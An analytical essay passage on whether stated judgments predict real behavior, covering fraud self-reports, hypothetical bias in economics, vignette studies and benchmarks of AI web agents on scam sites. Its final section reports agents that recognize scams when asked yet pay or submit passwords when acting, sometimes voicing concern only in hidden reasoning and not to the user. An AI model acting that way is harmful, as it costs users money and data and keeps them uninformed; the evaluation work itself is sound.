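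Buying lottery tickets and a taste for financial risk were associated with more self-reported and more recorded incidents. Loneliness, answering unknown calls, talking with telemarketers and opening every piece of mail were associated only with more self-reported incidents, while being a woman and having less social contact were associated only with more recorded incidents. DeLiema and colleagues conclude that self-reported victimization is an imperfect measure of actual victimization.

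That is probably true, but the two lists would differ somewhat even if everyone's memory were perfect. The self-reports covered fraud and exploitation generally, while the records covered only mail fraud, which answering unknown calls doesn't expose anyone to. A characteristic can also be statistically significant in one analysis and narrowly miss significance in the other even when there is no real difference between them. It is more telling that opening every piece of mail, the habit most relevant to mail fraud, predicted what people reported but did not significantly predict what the postal inspectors recorded.

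#### Other security habits

The same difficulty shows up in ordinary computer use. *Can People Self-Report Security Accurately?* (2017) compared 122 people's survey answers with six weeks of their recorded behavior. The answers correlated with only a few behaviors, mostly ones that require a specific, regular action. The researchers' explanation is that security is almost never people's goal when they use a computer, so they don't notice much of their own behavior. Judging whether an email is genuine seems to be a clear case, since most people do it while trying to get through their inbox.

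With 122 people, though, a study would miss a true correlation of 0.2 about 40% of the time, so some of the behaviors without a detectable correlation may have had a weak one. Small samples are a general problem here, since detecting a correlation of 0.2 four times out of five takes about 190 people. In *When Trust Overrides Caution*, Lukins, Chitare and colleagues ran a realistic spear-phishing campaign on members of the public, which is difficult to do, but with only 20 younger and 21 older adults. That is enough people to observe how they react to such messages, but a correlation with confidence would have to be about 0.4 to be detectable with any reliability.

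Surveys can also make people look more predictable than they are. Redmiles and colleagues asked respondents how quickly they usually install updates and how quickly they would install the one in front of them. The answers were closely related. The average odds ratio was 5.85, meaning that each step toward slower updating in general multiplied the odds of a slower answer about this update by almost six. When the researchers used logs to compare each computer's past delays with its delay for the update in question, the odds ratio was 1.55. Past delays did predict the new one, but much less strongly than the survey suggested. We'd expect this if respondents answered both questions from the same general idea of how they behave, while their actual delays also depended on whether they were busy that day.

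The ideal study of fraud would record people's confidence, stage a scam months later and match each person's answers to their behavior. Pavlica's (2025) master's thesis on phishing detection, *Inimkeskne andmepüügituvastus*, includes two of these elements, a simulated phishing exercise for employees and a survey of their self-efficacy, or belief in their own ability to cope.

The best result for ranking people is the 61% from Rush, for a questionnaire that partly asked about the habit the scam relied on. General beliefs about one's own vulnerability did worse. Among the employees and the two age groups, those who considered themselves less vulnerable were fooled more often.

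### Which scams work

Even if people can't say whether they would be fooled, their reactions might still show which scams are more dangerous. In *The Phishing Email Suspicion Test (PEST)*, Hakim, Ebner and colleagues (2020) checked this with 84 of the simulated phishing emails from the 21-day experiment. The field results gave the share of recipients who had clicked on each one. The researchers mixed these emails with others and asked 97 students who had not been in that experiment to rate how suspicious each looked.

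Emails that looked less suspicious to the students tended to have fooled more people in the field, with a rank correlation of −0.22. (A figure caption in the article and a later summary by Pehlivanoglu and colleagues both reverse this relationship.) If you picked the less suspicious of any two of these emails, you would identify the one that had fooled more people roughly 57% of the time. The correlation was barely significant (p = 0.048), and Hakim and colleagues call for a replication.

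The real relationship is probably stronger than the measured one, because each email went to only about 40 people. Of the 84 emails, 40 got no clicks. If 3% of recipients click on a typical email, 40 recipients produce 1.2 clicks on average, so whether a given email gets none or two is largely luck. Ratings can't predict that part of the variation. A company that wanted to use such ratings to choose emails for a training exercise would test them better by sending fewer different emails, each to more people.

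The correlation is also only a partial test of effect prediction. The ratings contain some information about which emails work, but the emails differed in many ways at once, so the correlation doesn't show whether people would correctly predict the effect of adding a deadline or changing the sender.

Redmiles and colleagues compared survey answers with logs of software updates, looking at individual features. The survey partly matched the logs on how update speed varied by program. In both, people were slower to update Adobe Flash (which plays animations and video) than the web browser Firefox or the document viewer Adobe Reader. People also updated Opera, another browser, much faster in the logs, but this difference didn't appear in the survey.

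In the logs, how quickly people updated was related to the length of the message, whether it mentioned a restart, and whether it mentioned only security or other improvements too. None of these made a detectable difference to what survey respondents said they would do.

Nobody assigned the messages at random, so the logged differences may not be effects of the wording, and they don't establish that people are wrong about how wording affects them. Only one pair of messages allowed a comparison of restart requirements within the same program, and Adobe released those two updates two years apart. Redmiles and colleagues report that users were slower to install the one that required a restart, after allowing for their usual speed. But that was the 2010 update, and the paper's year-by-year figures show faster updating of Adobe Reader in 2010 than in 2012. With only two messages, anything else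 that changed between those years could be responsible for the difference.

A more basic problem with the survey answers is that many respondents apparently hadn't taken in the message. Those who said they would install an update for its new features were not significantly more likely to have seen a message that mentioned new features. Those who said they would put it off because of the restart or the time it took were no more likely to have seen a message about a restart. Removing respondents whose reasons contradicted the message left 981 people. Among them, experience of crashes was related to how quickly they said they would update in much the same way as in the logs, which had not been true of the full sample. The message's wording still made no detectable difference.

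A survey can't show the effect of a detail that respondents overlook. People overlook details in real messages too, but not necessarily the same ones. For example, someone with six unsaved documents open has a reason to check whether a message mentions a restart, but a restart described in a survey has no consequences for the respondent.

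## How far do answers about hypothetical choices match real ones?

Economists have studied answers to hypothetical questions for longer than security researchers have, because they often need to put a price on things that nobody sells. In 1972, they first compared what people said they would pay with what people actually paid. Interest grew after the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill, when lawyers had to put a dollar figure on cleaning up the oil and protecting Alaska's wildlife, as Crane (2018) recounts in *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to*. Payments are also easier to compare with people's answers than clicks or phone calls are, because the answer and the behavior are both in dollars.

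### Stated and actual payments

Suppose researchers show a framed photograph to 200 people. They ask a randomly chosen half what they would pay for it, and the average answer is $12. The other half make offers they have to honor, and these average $8. The usual measure of hypothetical bias is the ratio of stated to actual payment, which is 1 when there is no bias. Here it is 12/8 = 1.5, so people overstated what they would pay by 50% on average.

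Ratios are less informative for acts that people either do or don't do, because the same error can look large or small depending on which outcome we count. In the invented phishing example near the start, 6% of staff said they would click and 23% did, a ratio of 0.26. If we instead count the people who don't click, 94% said they wouldn't and 77% didn't, a ratio of 1.22.

*A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) collected 28 studies that measured stated and actual payments by the same method. These gave 83 ratios of stated to actual payments, ranging from 0.76 to 25.08. The mean ratio was 2.60, but the median was only 1.35, because a few extreme results pulled up the mean. Other reasonable summaries fall between the two. Dividing the average stated amount ($26.55) by the average actual amount ($11.69) gives 2.27, and dividing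 the medians ($7.18 and $3.67) gives 1.96. Estimates of how much people overstate therefore range from 35% to 160% across these four summaries of the same data.

This sensitivity helps explain why reviews disagree. The common claim that people overstate by a factor of about three comes from List and Gallet's 2001 meta-analysis, which also included studies of what people would demand to give something up. Murphy and colleagues point out that there were only eight such observations, and that two of them, from a single study, had ratios of stated to actual amounts at least 17 times the mean of the others. That study measured the two amounts with different methods, so its ratios may reflect the change of method. List and Gallet's finding that the bias is smaller for private goods (things people buy for themselves) than for public goods (such as clean rivers) held up better when Murphy and colleagues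 reworked the data.

Larger reviews mostly find that people say they would spend about twice what they actually spend. Crane reports this factor for the 131 studies that Penn and Hu (2018) analyzed in *Understanding Hypothetical Bias*, and *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* gives the same factor from 462 observations in 87 studies. The gap seems to be much smaller for consumer goods. Schmidt and Bijmolt estimated a factor of about 1.2 in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, which combined 115 results covering more than 24,000 observations.

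All of these figures depend on what counts as an actual payment. In most of the studies, people paid in an experiment, often with money the researchers had just given them. Hu told Crane that the twofold gap could therefore be an underestimate.

### Goods, fields and methods

Choice experiments estimate what something is worth to people without asking them to name a price. Respondents repeatedly choose between options that differ in several features, including price, and researchers infer the value of each feature from the choices. This is closer than naming a price to a vignette evaluation of an AI model, where the model also has to make a decision. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 57 studies that compared choices in these experiments with more realistic ones.

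| Field | Studies | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | 15 | Mixed |
| Consumer goods | 18 | 11 found strong evidence of bias |
| Health | 10 | 7 found little or no bias |
| Transport | 14 | Only 2 found no significant bias |

In transport studies, people often understate how much they value saving time, which is the reverse of the usual pattern. A laboratory experiment on unexpected waiting used hypothetical and real versions that were otherwise identical. The value people placed on avoiding a hypothetical wait was 70% of the value they placed on avoiding a real one. Drivers on a toll road in California also paid more to save time than survey answers implied.

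Haghani and colleagues suggest that hypothetical choices might match real ones well in health because patients and doctors take questions about treatment more seriously than shoppers take questions about products such as pasta. Study design could also explain the match. All ten health studies compared the same people's hypothetical and actual choices, while the other fields often compared separate groups. Someone who has already chosen a treatment may repeat that choice in a survey to appear consistent. One environmental study that tried both designs found less bias when the same people answered the hypothetical question and made the real payment, and Murphy and colleagues saw the same tendency across studies.

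Hypothetical answers seem to be more biased when a choice can make people look generous. In an experiment that Haghani and colleagues describe, people overstated what they would contribute to a wildlife campaign, but showed no significant bias when choosing a voucher for themselves. The experimenters think that people get some satisfaction from presenting themselves well, which they can do in a survey without spending any money. Questions about scams probably have this problem too, since few people enjoy describing themselves as easy to fool.

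Researchers agree less on whether choice experiments reduce the bias. Murphy and colleagues found that methods based on choices came closer to actual payments than other methods, and Penn and Hu also associate choice experiments with less bias. Schmidt and Bijmolt found the opposite for consumer goods, where indirect methods overstated what people would pay by more than direct questions did. Researchers don't assign methods to goods at random, though. Murphy and colleagues note that surveys about public goods tend to use referendum questions, while studies of private goods tend to use auctions, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the method from the effect of the good.

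### Three remedies

Crane reports that Penn and Hu estimate that warning respondents about hypothetical bias reduced the gap between stated and actual spending by 41%. Discounting answers that respondents were unsure of reduced it by 99%, and giving them a reason to answer truthfully reduced it by 95%. If people say they would pay $40 but actually pay $20, the stated amount would fall to about $32 with a warning and to $21 or less with either of the other methods.

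I don't think these figures settle which remedy to use. They come from comparing different studies, and researchers may choose a remedy partly because of how much bias they expect, who the respondents are or which good is being valued. The figures are also averages, so a remedy that overcorrects in some studies and undercorrects in others could look nearly perfect.

#### Warning people about the bias

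Before asking the hypothetical questions, the researchers warn respondents that people usually overstate in such surveys, explain why this might happen and ask them to answer as they would in real life. This warning is called "cheap talk", a game theory term for communication that commits nobody to anything.

Part II of the review by Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues (2021) covers 56 tests of cheap talk and other remedies in choice experiments. About half of the tests had no realistic benchmark and only checked whether the remedy lowered the stated values. Cheap talk does well on that check, but the check is weak because a remedy that lowers every answer will seem to work even if the original answers were accurate. Results are more mixed in studies with a benchmark. In one that compared stated values with apple purchases in a field experiment, cheap talk lowered the values of most features,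 but most of the reductions were not statistically significant.

When people say how much money they would need to do something, a lower amount can be less accurate, though many researchers would take it as a sign of less bias. In one case from Africa, researchers asked people how large a cash payment they would need to take part in a public hygiene program. Those who had time to think before answering named lower amounts than those who didn't. When the program ran, both groups' amounts turned out to be too low, and the group that had time to think was further off.

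The warning also seems to wear off. Howard, Roe and Nisbet (2019), in *Hypothetical Bias Mitigation in Choice Experiments*, asked Ohio residents to choose between policies for reducing farm pollution and algal blooms in Lake Erie. Respondents were more attentive to price immediately after the warning, but the effect faded as they made more choices. Some researchers therefore remind respondents with every question that they can decline all the options. In an experiment on novel foods that included real purchases, the repeated reminder removed or reduced the bias for various features.

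Cheap talk may sometimes have seemed to fail because there was little bias to correct. In their 2019 meta-analysis, *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias*, Penn and Hu found that cheap talk works better when the actual bias is larger. It also works better for public goods and when researchers remind people of their budgets.

#### Discounting uncertain answers

Researchers can ask people who say yes to a hypothetical purchase or donation how sure they are, then count unsure answers as no. In an early study, stated donations were well above real ones overall, but the difference was not significant for people who were very certain of their yes.

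It is hard to decide how certain people must be for their yes to count. Suppose 60 out of 100 people say they would give $10, of whom 45 rate their certainty at 7 or more out of 10, and 30 rate it at 9 or more. If 30 people in a comparable group really do give, a cutoff of 9 removes the bias, while a cutoff of 7 leaves half of it. Researchers could pick the right cutoff if they knew how many people really give, but they usually run the survey because they don't know.

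Haghani and colleagues report no consensus on how to use certainty ratings in choice experiments, and say that the wrong method can make the bias worse. In a study of flood protection, allowing for uncertainty raised the stated value, when it should have lowered it if people were overstating. The ratings are also easily influenced, and one study found that they can depend on irrelevant information.

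#### Making answers count

The third remedy has the clearest theory behind it, which Haghani and colleagues trace to Carson and Groves (2007). An answer is consequential if the respondent cares about the outcome and believes the answer could affect both what happens and what they pay. The respondent's best strategy is then to answer truthfully.

Suppose a yes-or-no survey asks about a river cleanup that would cost each household $50. Someone who values the cleanup at $30 would lose $20 if it went ahead. If they think their answer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of deciding the matter, saying yes has an expected cost of 0.2 cents, which is tiny but still makes "no" the better answer. If they think the chance is zero, neither answer costs them anything, and in theory they have no reason to prefer the truth. Economists call this a knife edge because the prediction changes as soon as the probability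 rises above zero.

Both parts of the condition matter. If the same person thinks the survey could bring about the cleanup but somebody else will pay, they should say yes, because they would get something worth $30 for free. Telling such respondents that the survey will influence policy could increase the overstatement. Some respondents seem to think this way. Haghani and colleagues cite a choice experiment in which people deliberately misrepresented their preferences to influence the result.

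Field experiments partly support the theory, since people gave truthful answers about public goods when they believed they had more than a weak chance of influencing policy. But under the theory, a loss of 0.2 cents is enough of an incentive, and I doubt many people calculate like that. A consequential survey may work mainly because people read the questions more carefully when they expect someone to act on the answers.

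### Why not divide by two?

The simplest correction would be to divide every stated amount by the average ratio of stated to real amounts. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which deals with damage from oil spills, proposed dividing by two. Two is close to the average ratio in the larger reviews, but halving every answer would make many individual estimates worse. For example, if people value an hour of avoided waiting at $10 and say $7, as the waiting experiment would suggest, halving their answer gives $3.50 and raises the error from 30% to 65%.

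The factor also changes with the amount. Murphy and colleagues fitted a formula to their data in which

ln(actual) = 0.199 + 0.498 × ln(stated) + 0.046 × [ln(stated)]²

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a stated $10 it predicts an actual payment of $4.90, a ratio of 2.0. For a stated $100 it predicts about $32, a ratio of 3.1. Yet in discussing their results, Murphy and colleagues give a ratio of essentially 1 for $10 and 2 for $32.50, presumably from a version of the model with more variables. So even with a single dataset, it isn't clear whether to halve a $10 answer or leave it alone. The formula accounts for 83% of the variation in actual payments, but much of that is probably because expensive things are expensive in both settings.

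The bias also varies between respondents, and in one study of a public good it was three times as large for men as for women. A correction for the bias can go out of date. Researchers used a choice experiment to predict how consumers would respond to companies' social responsibility. Their predicted market shares were almost exactly right at first, but the survey answers couldn't reproduce later changes in the real market.

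#### How many people buy, and what they pay extra for

Within a single survey, the answers to one question can also need a large correction while the answers to another need none. In an experiment with beef steaks, people in the hypothetical version greatly overstated how likely they were to buy a steak at all, but showed no significant bias in how much extra they said they would pay for a better one. An experiment on the color of salmon had a similar result, and Haghani and colleagues found this pattern in many of the studies they reviewed.

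The standard model of such choices shows how this can happen. The probability of buying is 1/(1 + e^−u), where u = a + b × (1 if the steak is tender) − c × price. The constant a is the general appeal of buying, b is the appeal of tenderness, and c is the dislike of paying. The extra amount someone would pay for tenderness is b/c, which doesn't depend on a.

Suppose b is 1 and c is 0.5 in both settings, so that tenderness is worth $2 extra. Asking hypothetically raises a from 2 to 4, because people can say "I'd buy it" without paying. At a price of $8, 12% of people actually buy the ordinary steak, but 50% say they would. For the tender steak, the figures are 27% and 73%. The survey gives the correct $2 value for tenderness but greatly overstates sales. It also overstates how much tenderness increases sales, at 23 percentage points instead of 15, so whether it predicts the effect of tenderness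 correctly depends on whether we measure that effect in dollars or in buyers.

Hypothetical answers also usually differ from real ones in how random they are. In this model, that difference multiplies a, b and c by the same number, which changes the probabilities but not the trade-off b/c. Trade-offs therefore carry over from surveys to real life more easily than sales or the sizes of individual effects.

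#### A correct average with a wrong effect

Survey answers can match real behavior on average and still be wrong about what affects it. Suppose 20% of people say they would click on an email whether or not it has a deadline, but 15% actually click without a deadline and 25% with one. If half of the emails have deadlines, the average is 20% in both cases, but the survey doesn't show that a deadline raises the click rate by 10 percentage points.

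Fitzgerald (2024), in *Identifying the Impact of Hypothetical Stakes on Experimental Outcomes and Treatment Effects*, makes this argument in general form. Let D be 1 if the feature of interest is present (the deadline) and S be 1 if the choice is hypothetical. Then

outcome = α + β₁D + β₂S + β₃(D × S)

The feature changes the outcome by β₁ when stakes are real and by β₁ + β₃ when they are hypothetical, so β₃ is the bias in the effect. Most research on hypothetical bias compares only averages, and the difference between them is β₂ plus β₃ times the share of cases with the feature. In the email example, β₂ is 5, β₃ is −10 and half the cases have the feature, so the difference is 5 − 10 × ½ = 0. Researchers can't find β₃ from that total, so they have to vary both the feature and the stakes in the same experiment.

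Fitzgerald reanalyzed three experiments that did this. One was a dictator game, in which a person divides €5 between themselves and a stranger. Another offered people yogurt in a virtual supermarket or in an ordinary survey. The third tested anchoring, in which people's answers shift toward a number they saw beforehand. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals based on his standard errors.

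| Outcome | Feature varied | Hypothetical bias in the average | Hypothetical bias in the feature's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of €5 given to a stranger | Whether the money starts in the giver's envelope or the stranger's | +9.3 points (4 to 14) | −9.5 points (−20 to 1) |
| Choosing to buy a yogurt | Virtual supermarket or not | +18 points (10 to 26) | +5 points (−11 to 21) |
| Numerical answer from 0 to 100 | Number shown beforehand, from 0 to 100 | +6.0 (1.5 to 10.6) | +0.02 per point of that number (−0.13 to 0.16) |

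The average was clearly biased in all three cases. The bias in the effect was a different size each time, and in the dictator game it had the opposite sign. Fitzgerald concludes that researchers can't use a test of averages to show that hypothetical stakes don't bias effects. This follows from the algebra, regardless of the data. But none of the three biases in effects is statistically distinguishable from zero, so the experiments don't establish that hypothetical stakes do bias effects.

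This imprecision is hard to avoid because, with four equal groups, the standard error of β₃ is twice that of the difference in averages. Detecting a bias of the same size therefore takes four times as many people. Studies that report "similar effects" in surveys and in real life often couldn't have detected a moderate difference between the two.

An experiment on food additives that Haghani and colleagues describe provides some more direct evidence that hypothetical questions can change which information matters. Information about taste had more influence on people who had to buy and eat the food, while information about health risks had more influence on people making hypothetical choices, so a food company relying on a survey would have emphasized the wrong message.

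### Vignettes about hiring, voting and a misdirected email

Most vignettes don't ask about payments. Several studies have compared people's answers to them with what people did in nearly the same situation.

#### What employers say about criminal records

In *Walking the Talk?* (2005), Pager and Quillian compared employers' survey answers with how the same employers had treated job applicants. In Milwaukee, pairs of young men had posed as applicants for entry-level jobs at 350 firms, and one man in each pair presented a criminal record. Months later, interviewers phoned the firms, and 199 responded to a vignette about an applicant with a drug conviction who closely resembled the man with the record. The applicant in the vignette was the same race as the pair who had applied to the firm.

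About 60% of employers said they would be somewhat or very likely to hire a hypothetical applicant with a criminal record, and the applicant's race made no difference to their answers. In an earlier field experiment, employers had called back 17% of white applicants with a record and 5% of black applicants with one.

The gap between 60% and those callback rates could reflect competition for jobs as well as hypothetical bias. The vignette describes one applicant with no competitors, while a real vacancy may attract dozens. Even without a record, only 34% of white applicants and 14% of black applicants got a callback, so employers could have answered honestly about whom they would consider and still have called back far fewer. The result on race is stronger evidence against the vignette, because employers called back white applicants with a record more than three times as often as black applicants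 with one, and the survey answers showed no sign of this difference.

Pager and Quillian also found that employers who said they were likely to hire the man in the vignette were no more likely than the others to have called back the applicant with a record. However, at the callback rates above, only about 20 of the 199 employers would have called that applicant back, which is too few to rule out a modest relationship.

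#### Swiss citizenship votes

The most encouraging comparison comes from Switzerland, where many municipalities let residents vote on individual immigrants' applications for citizenship between 1970 and 2003. Before each vote, residents received an official description of the applicant. In *Who Gets a Swiss Passport?* (2013), Hainmueller and Hangartner used these descriptions to find out which characteristics made residents more likely to vote against an applicant. According to MIT News, immigrants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were 40 percent less likely to gain citizenship than otherwise similar applicants.

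In *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) then asked a representative sample of the Swiss population that had held the votes to judge invented applicants with the same kinds of characteristics. Some respondents read a short description of the applicants, while others saw a conjoint table, which lists each characteristic on its own line. Some judged one applicant at a time and others saw two side by side.

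Answers to the table with two applicants came closest to the real votes. On average, the estimated effect of a characteristic on an applicant's support was within 2 percentage points of its effect in the referendums. This comparison did not test whether the answers matched applicants' overall level of support.

Whether a 2-point error is small depends on the size of the real effect. It would be small for origin, which had a large effect in the referendums. But if a characteristic changed the vote by only 1 point, a survey showing no effect would still be within 2 points. The agreement is notable partly because the referendums had ended years before the survey, so attitudes had time to change.

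#### An email meant for someone else

Petzold and Wolbring's *What Can We Learn From Factorial Surveys About Human Behavior?* (2019) describes a design that is easy to adapt to phishing. A factorial survey is a vignette study in which researchers randomly vary details of the situation. Petzold and Wolbring randomly assigned students to a field experiment or a survey. In the field experiment, students received an emailed scholarship notice apparently meant for somebody else. The intended recipient had a German or an Arabic name, and the scholarship was either a full one or money for books. The researchers recorded whether the students helped the message reach the right person. Students in the survey saw a picture of the same email and said what they would do.

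The share of students who said they would help differed from the share who did, but changing the name or the scholarship had similar relative effects in both groups. Because students were randomly chosen to get the real email, the difference in shares can't be due to different kinds of students taking part. The similarity in effects is less certain, because comparing effects requires far more people than comparing overall shares.

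#### Job applications in Germany

Forster and Neugebauer's *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior* (2024) used an even closer match in one respect, because it tested the same employers both times. The researchers sent 3,002 applications to job vacancies in Germany and recorded the responses. Eight weeks later, they surveyed the employers about nearly identical applicants. The survey answers did not reliably match how the employers had responded to the real applications.

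This result is harder to dismiss than Pager and Quillian's because it draws on far more applications and compares the effects of applicants' characteristics, which vignettes are supposed to measure well. It also shows that we can't explain failures just by saying that the survey asked the wrong people or described a different situation.

#### Why the results differ

The findings disagree partly because the studies compare different things. Petzold and Wolbring's study would count as a failure if they had reported only how many students helped. The Swiss study looks good partly because its main result is about effects. But the two hiring studies found problems with effects too, so this can't be the whole explanation.

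I think the most important difference is how closely answering the survey resembled making the real decision. Swiss voters, like the survey respondents, learned about most applicants from a written list of characteristics and then decided yes or no, and in both cases that was nearly the whole task. An employer has to compare applicants, fit the work around other duties and live with the result. They may sort through a pile of applications in minutes and never reach the detail that a vignette would show them. The survey on software updates described earlier had a related problem, because many respondents hadn't taken in the message they were asked about.

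Yamamoto made a similar point about the Swiss study, telling MIT News that real decisions have components that don't exist in surveys. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a good result for one kind of vignette applies to another. A written question about whether to approve an application may be a good test of decisions people make by reading applications, but a poor test of decisions they make while doing something else.

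People's answers probably also depend on how they want to appear. An employer on the phone with an interviewer has an obvious reason not to admit to treating black and white applicants differently. This would hide the effect of race but not that of, say, work experience. The wildlife experiment suggests that people also hide the effect of money when a choice has a moral side. But the wish to look good doesn't explain everything. The Swiss respondents also had a reason to hide their dislike of some nationalities, yet the survey captured the effects of applicants' characteristics well. Listing many characteristics in a table may help, since respondents can then reject an applicant without revealing that nationality was the reason.

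A 2025 study of people's willingness to share, *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment*, adds risk as a possible factor. It draws on the theory of planned behavior, a psychological account of how intentions lead to actions. According to the theory, intentions predict an action less well when it carries high personal risk or the person has little control over it. This fits some of the results above, since a student risks almost nothing by passing on a misdirected email, while an employer can risk a lot by hiring the wrong person. By the same reasoning, a vignette should predict more accurately whether someone will report a suspicious email than whether they will hang up on a caller who says their savings are in danger.

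## Do AI models that recognize a scam when asked avoid it when acting?

In most of the human studies, the survey and the field test differed in several ways at once, such as when they took place and the details of the situation. ScamWorld comes closer to a clean comparison because six AI models visited the same scam websites under two instructions, one to say whether the site was a scam and the other to run an errand there.

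### The same websites, two instructions

Wu and colleagues began with 88,009 web addresses that victims, watchdogs and authorities had reported as scams. Scam sites often go offline quickly, so the researchers recovered what pages they could, partly from web archives, and rebuilt 363 sites as working local copies. The copies are in 26 languages and include shops that never deliver, investment platforms, job offers that require a deposit and phishing pages. In about half of them, the researchers had to add the telltale claim or condition themselves, based on how that type of fraud usually works. They also built 53 legitimate sites in the same way, to identify agents that refuse everything.

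Each model attempted each of the 377 errands on the scam sites once, for a total of 2,262 episodes. At every step it received a screenshot, the web address and a list of the page's text and controls, and could then click, type, scroll or send the user a message. An agent counts as deceived if it took the final step. An episode counts as "detected" if the agent stopped before that step and warned the user that the site was fraudulent or suspicious.

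When asked directly, the models identified 97% of the scam sites. When running errands, they stopped and warned the user in 75% of episodes and were deceived in 22%. The remaining 3% of episodes ended without a warning or a final step, often because the agent got stuck. Using the 3% of sites that the models failed to identify when asked to predict how often the scams would succeed would have given a rate about seven times too low.

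Failure to recognize the sites explains very few of the deceptions. In 95% of them, the same model recognized the site as a scam when asked about it. The models' answers did help slightly in predicting which sites would deceive them. Models failed to recognize 5% of the sites that had deceived them and, by a rough calculation from the published figures, 3% of the others.

The 97% may overstate how well the models recognize scams. Some fake trust signals, such as invented reviews and security seals, appear only on the scam sites, so a model could get the right answer by spotting those. In a closer look at 80 sites, every model cited a fake trust signal on nearly all of them, but named the way the site took people's money on only 33% to 51%. These signals would be less reliable on the open web, where honest shops also display seals and glowing reviews.

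The 75% figure also counts vague suspicion as detection, which raises it. In 817 of the 1,700 detected episodes, the agent stopped before any of the decisive evidence appeared on the screen. If agents had to name a specific sign of fraud, detection rates would range from 58% to 80% across models, instead of 65% to 81%.

### Choosing the safest model

Suppose a bank wants to offer its customers a shopping assistant and must choose among these six models using only their answers to the direct question. The table shows what the bank would see, alongside what it would want to know.

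| Model | Scam sites identified when asked | Legitimate sites called scams when asked | Deceived on errands | Stopped and warned on errands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96% | 0% | 11% | 79% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 88% | 0% | 18% | 79% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 100% | 9% | 18% | 81% |
| Kimi K3 | 99% | 8% | 23% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99% | 2% | 26% | 72% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 98% | 6% | 35% | 65% |

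When asked to identify scam sites, Claude Haiku missed the most and Qwen missed the fewest, but they fell for scams equally often when acting. DeepSeek identified 98% of the sites and GPT-5.6 Luna identified 96%, yet DeepSeek fell for about three times as many scams.

Across the six models, the rank correlation between recognizing scams and being deceived by them is about +0.26. It would be negative if models that recognized more scams fell for fewer, and close to −1 if that relationship were strong. From lowest to highest recognition, Haiku ranks 1, Luna 2, DeepSeek 3, Kimi and Gemini tie at 4.5, and Qwen ranks 6. From least to most often deceived, Luna ranks 1, Haiku and Qwen tie at 2.5, Kimi ranks 4, Gemini 5 and DeepSeek 6. The calculation subtracts the average rank of 3.5 from each rank, multiplies each model's two results together and adds the six products. The sum is 4.5, and identical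 rankings would give 17, so the correlation is 4.5/17.

Of the 15 possible pairs of models, 13 have no tie on either measure. If the bank picked the model with better recognition, it would get the one deceived less often in 6 of those 13 pairs, about the same as tossing a coin.

Taking false alarms into account barely changes the correlation. It is about +0.25 when each model's recognition score is the average of its accuracy on scam sites and its accuracy on legitimate ones.

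Six models are too few to show that the true relationship is zero, let alone positive. Even with more models, it would be hard to rank them by the direct question, because it is too easy. Five of the six scored between 96% and 100%, and one percentage point is only about four sites. On the errands, the same models ranged from 11% to 35%. People who were better at judging emails, by contrast, were at least slightly less susceptible at home.

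Luna had the lowest deception rate on errands partly because it didn't finish some of them. About 10% of its scam episodes ended with neither a warning nor a final step, mostly because of its limitations as an agent. Without those episodes, its deception rate would be 12%, still the lowest.

### Noticing a risk and going ahead

Wu and colleagues point out that the two settings use different instructions, so the results do not show that an agent had recognized the same risks when it went ahead. A model may identify a site as a scam only because someone asks. To learn what agents notice during a task, researchers have to examine their reasoning and messages.

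In 220 of the 492 deceived episodes (45%), the agent mentioned a risk specific to that website before taking the final step. In one episode, it questioned a $150 rental deposit that would go to a private individual and, under the site's terms, not count toward the rent, but then paid it. In another, it noted that withdrawing a 100-ruble bonus required a 200-ruble payment, and then made the payment. Elsewhere, presumably using a looser standard, Wu and colleagues count 354 deceived episodes in which the agent expressed concern. In 317 of these, the agent justified going ahead by citing the user's request.

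Users would often not have known about the agent's concern. In 164 of the 220 episodes where an agent raised a concern near the end and also wrote a message with its final action, the concern appeared in its reasoning but in none of its messages.

To know how much noticing helps, we need to know how often agents noticed a risk and stopped, which the 45% does not show. The Scammer4U benchmark can be used to measure this. In *I Strongly Suspect This Website Is a Scam*, Roy, Halder and colleagues (2026) gave four models a user's personal details and sent them to 91 websites built to steal those details. They recorded whether "critical" data, such as a Social Security number, a payment card or a password, reached the attacker. A separate AI model read the agent's reasoning to judge whether the agent had flagged the site as suspicious.

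Roy and colleagues found that agents submitted critical data in 35.9% of the sessions in which they had flagged the site and in 66.1% of those in which they had not. These figures come from the condition with the strongest instructions, which told the agent to stop before any submission and ask itself whether the site was safe. Flagging therefore went with a rate of submission 30 points lower, a reduction of almost half. (The project's web page describes the 30 points as how much worse the agents did than they would have if noticing meant stopping. That shortfall is the 35.9%.)

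Agents submitted critical data in 49.4% of all sessions in that condition. For the two rates to average to 49.4%, agents must have flagged the site in about 55% of sessions, and those sessions must account for about 40% of all submissions. That 40% is close to the 45% in ScamWorld, even though the benchmarks used different models and websites. In both, agents had expressed some suspicion in a large minority of the failures.

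The 30-point difference may not be the effect of flagging, because crude scams are presumably both easier to flag and easier to resist for other reasons. It is also unclear how many of the flags came in time. The paper takes its title from a sentence the model Llama 4 Scout wrote at the end of a session, after it had submitted a Social Security number and card details. A flag that late could not have prevented the submission, so if the 35.9% includes such sessions, it overstates how often agents went ahead despite their own suspicions.

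1Password's test, SCAM, produced a clear case of a model recognizing a scam too late. Meller reports that Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the eight models tested, opened the fake Microsoft 365 page from the shared-timeline email described earlier, took the real password from the vault and submitted it. The model then told the user that the address was a lookalike and the page might be phishing, a correct explanation that would have received full marks if an evaluator had graded it on its own.

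### Payments and passwords

In ScamWorld, agents went ahead in 28% of the scams that requested a payment, but in only 2% of those that requested login credentials, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. When agents had raised a concern, they still went ahead in 328 of 1,433 payment episodes (23%) and in 3 of 360 episodes involving credentials, cards or wallets (1%).

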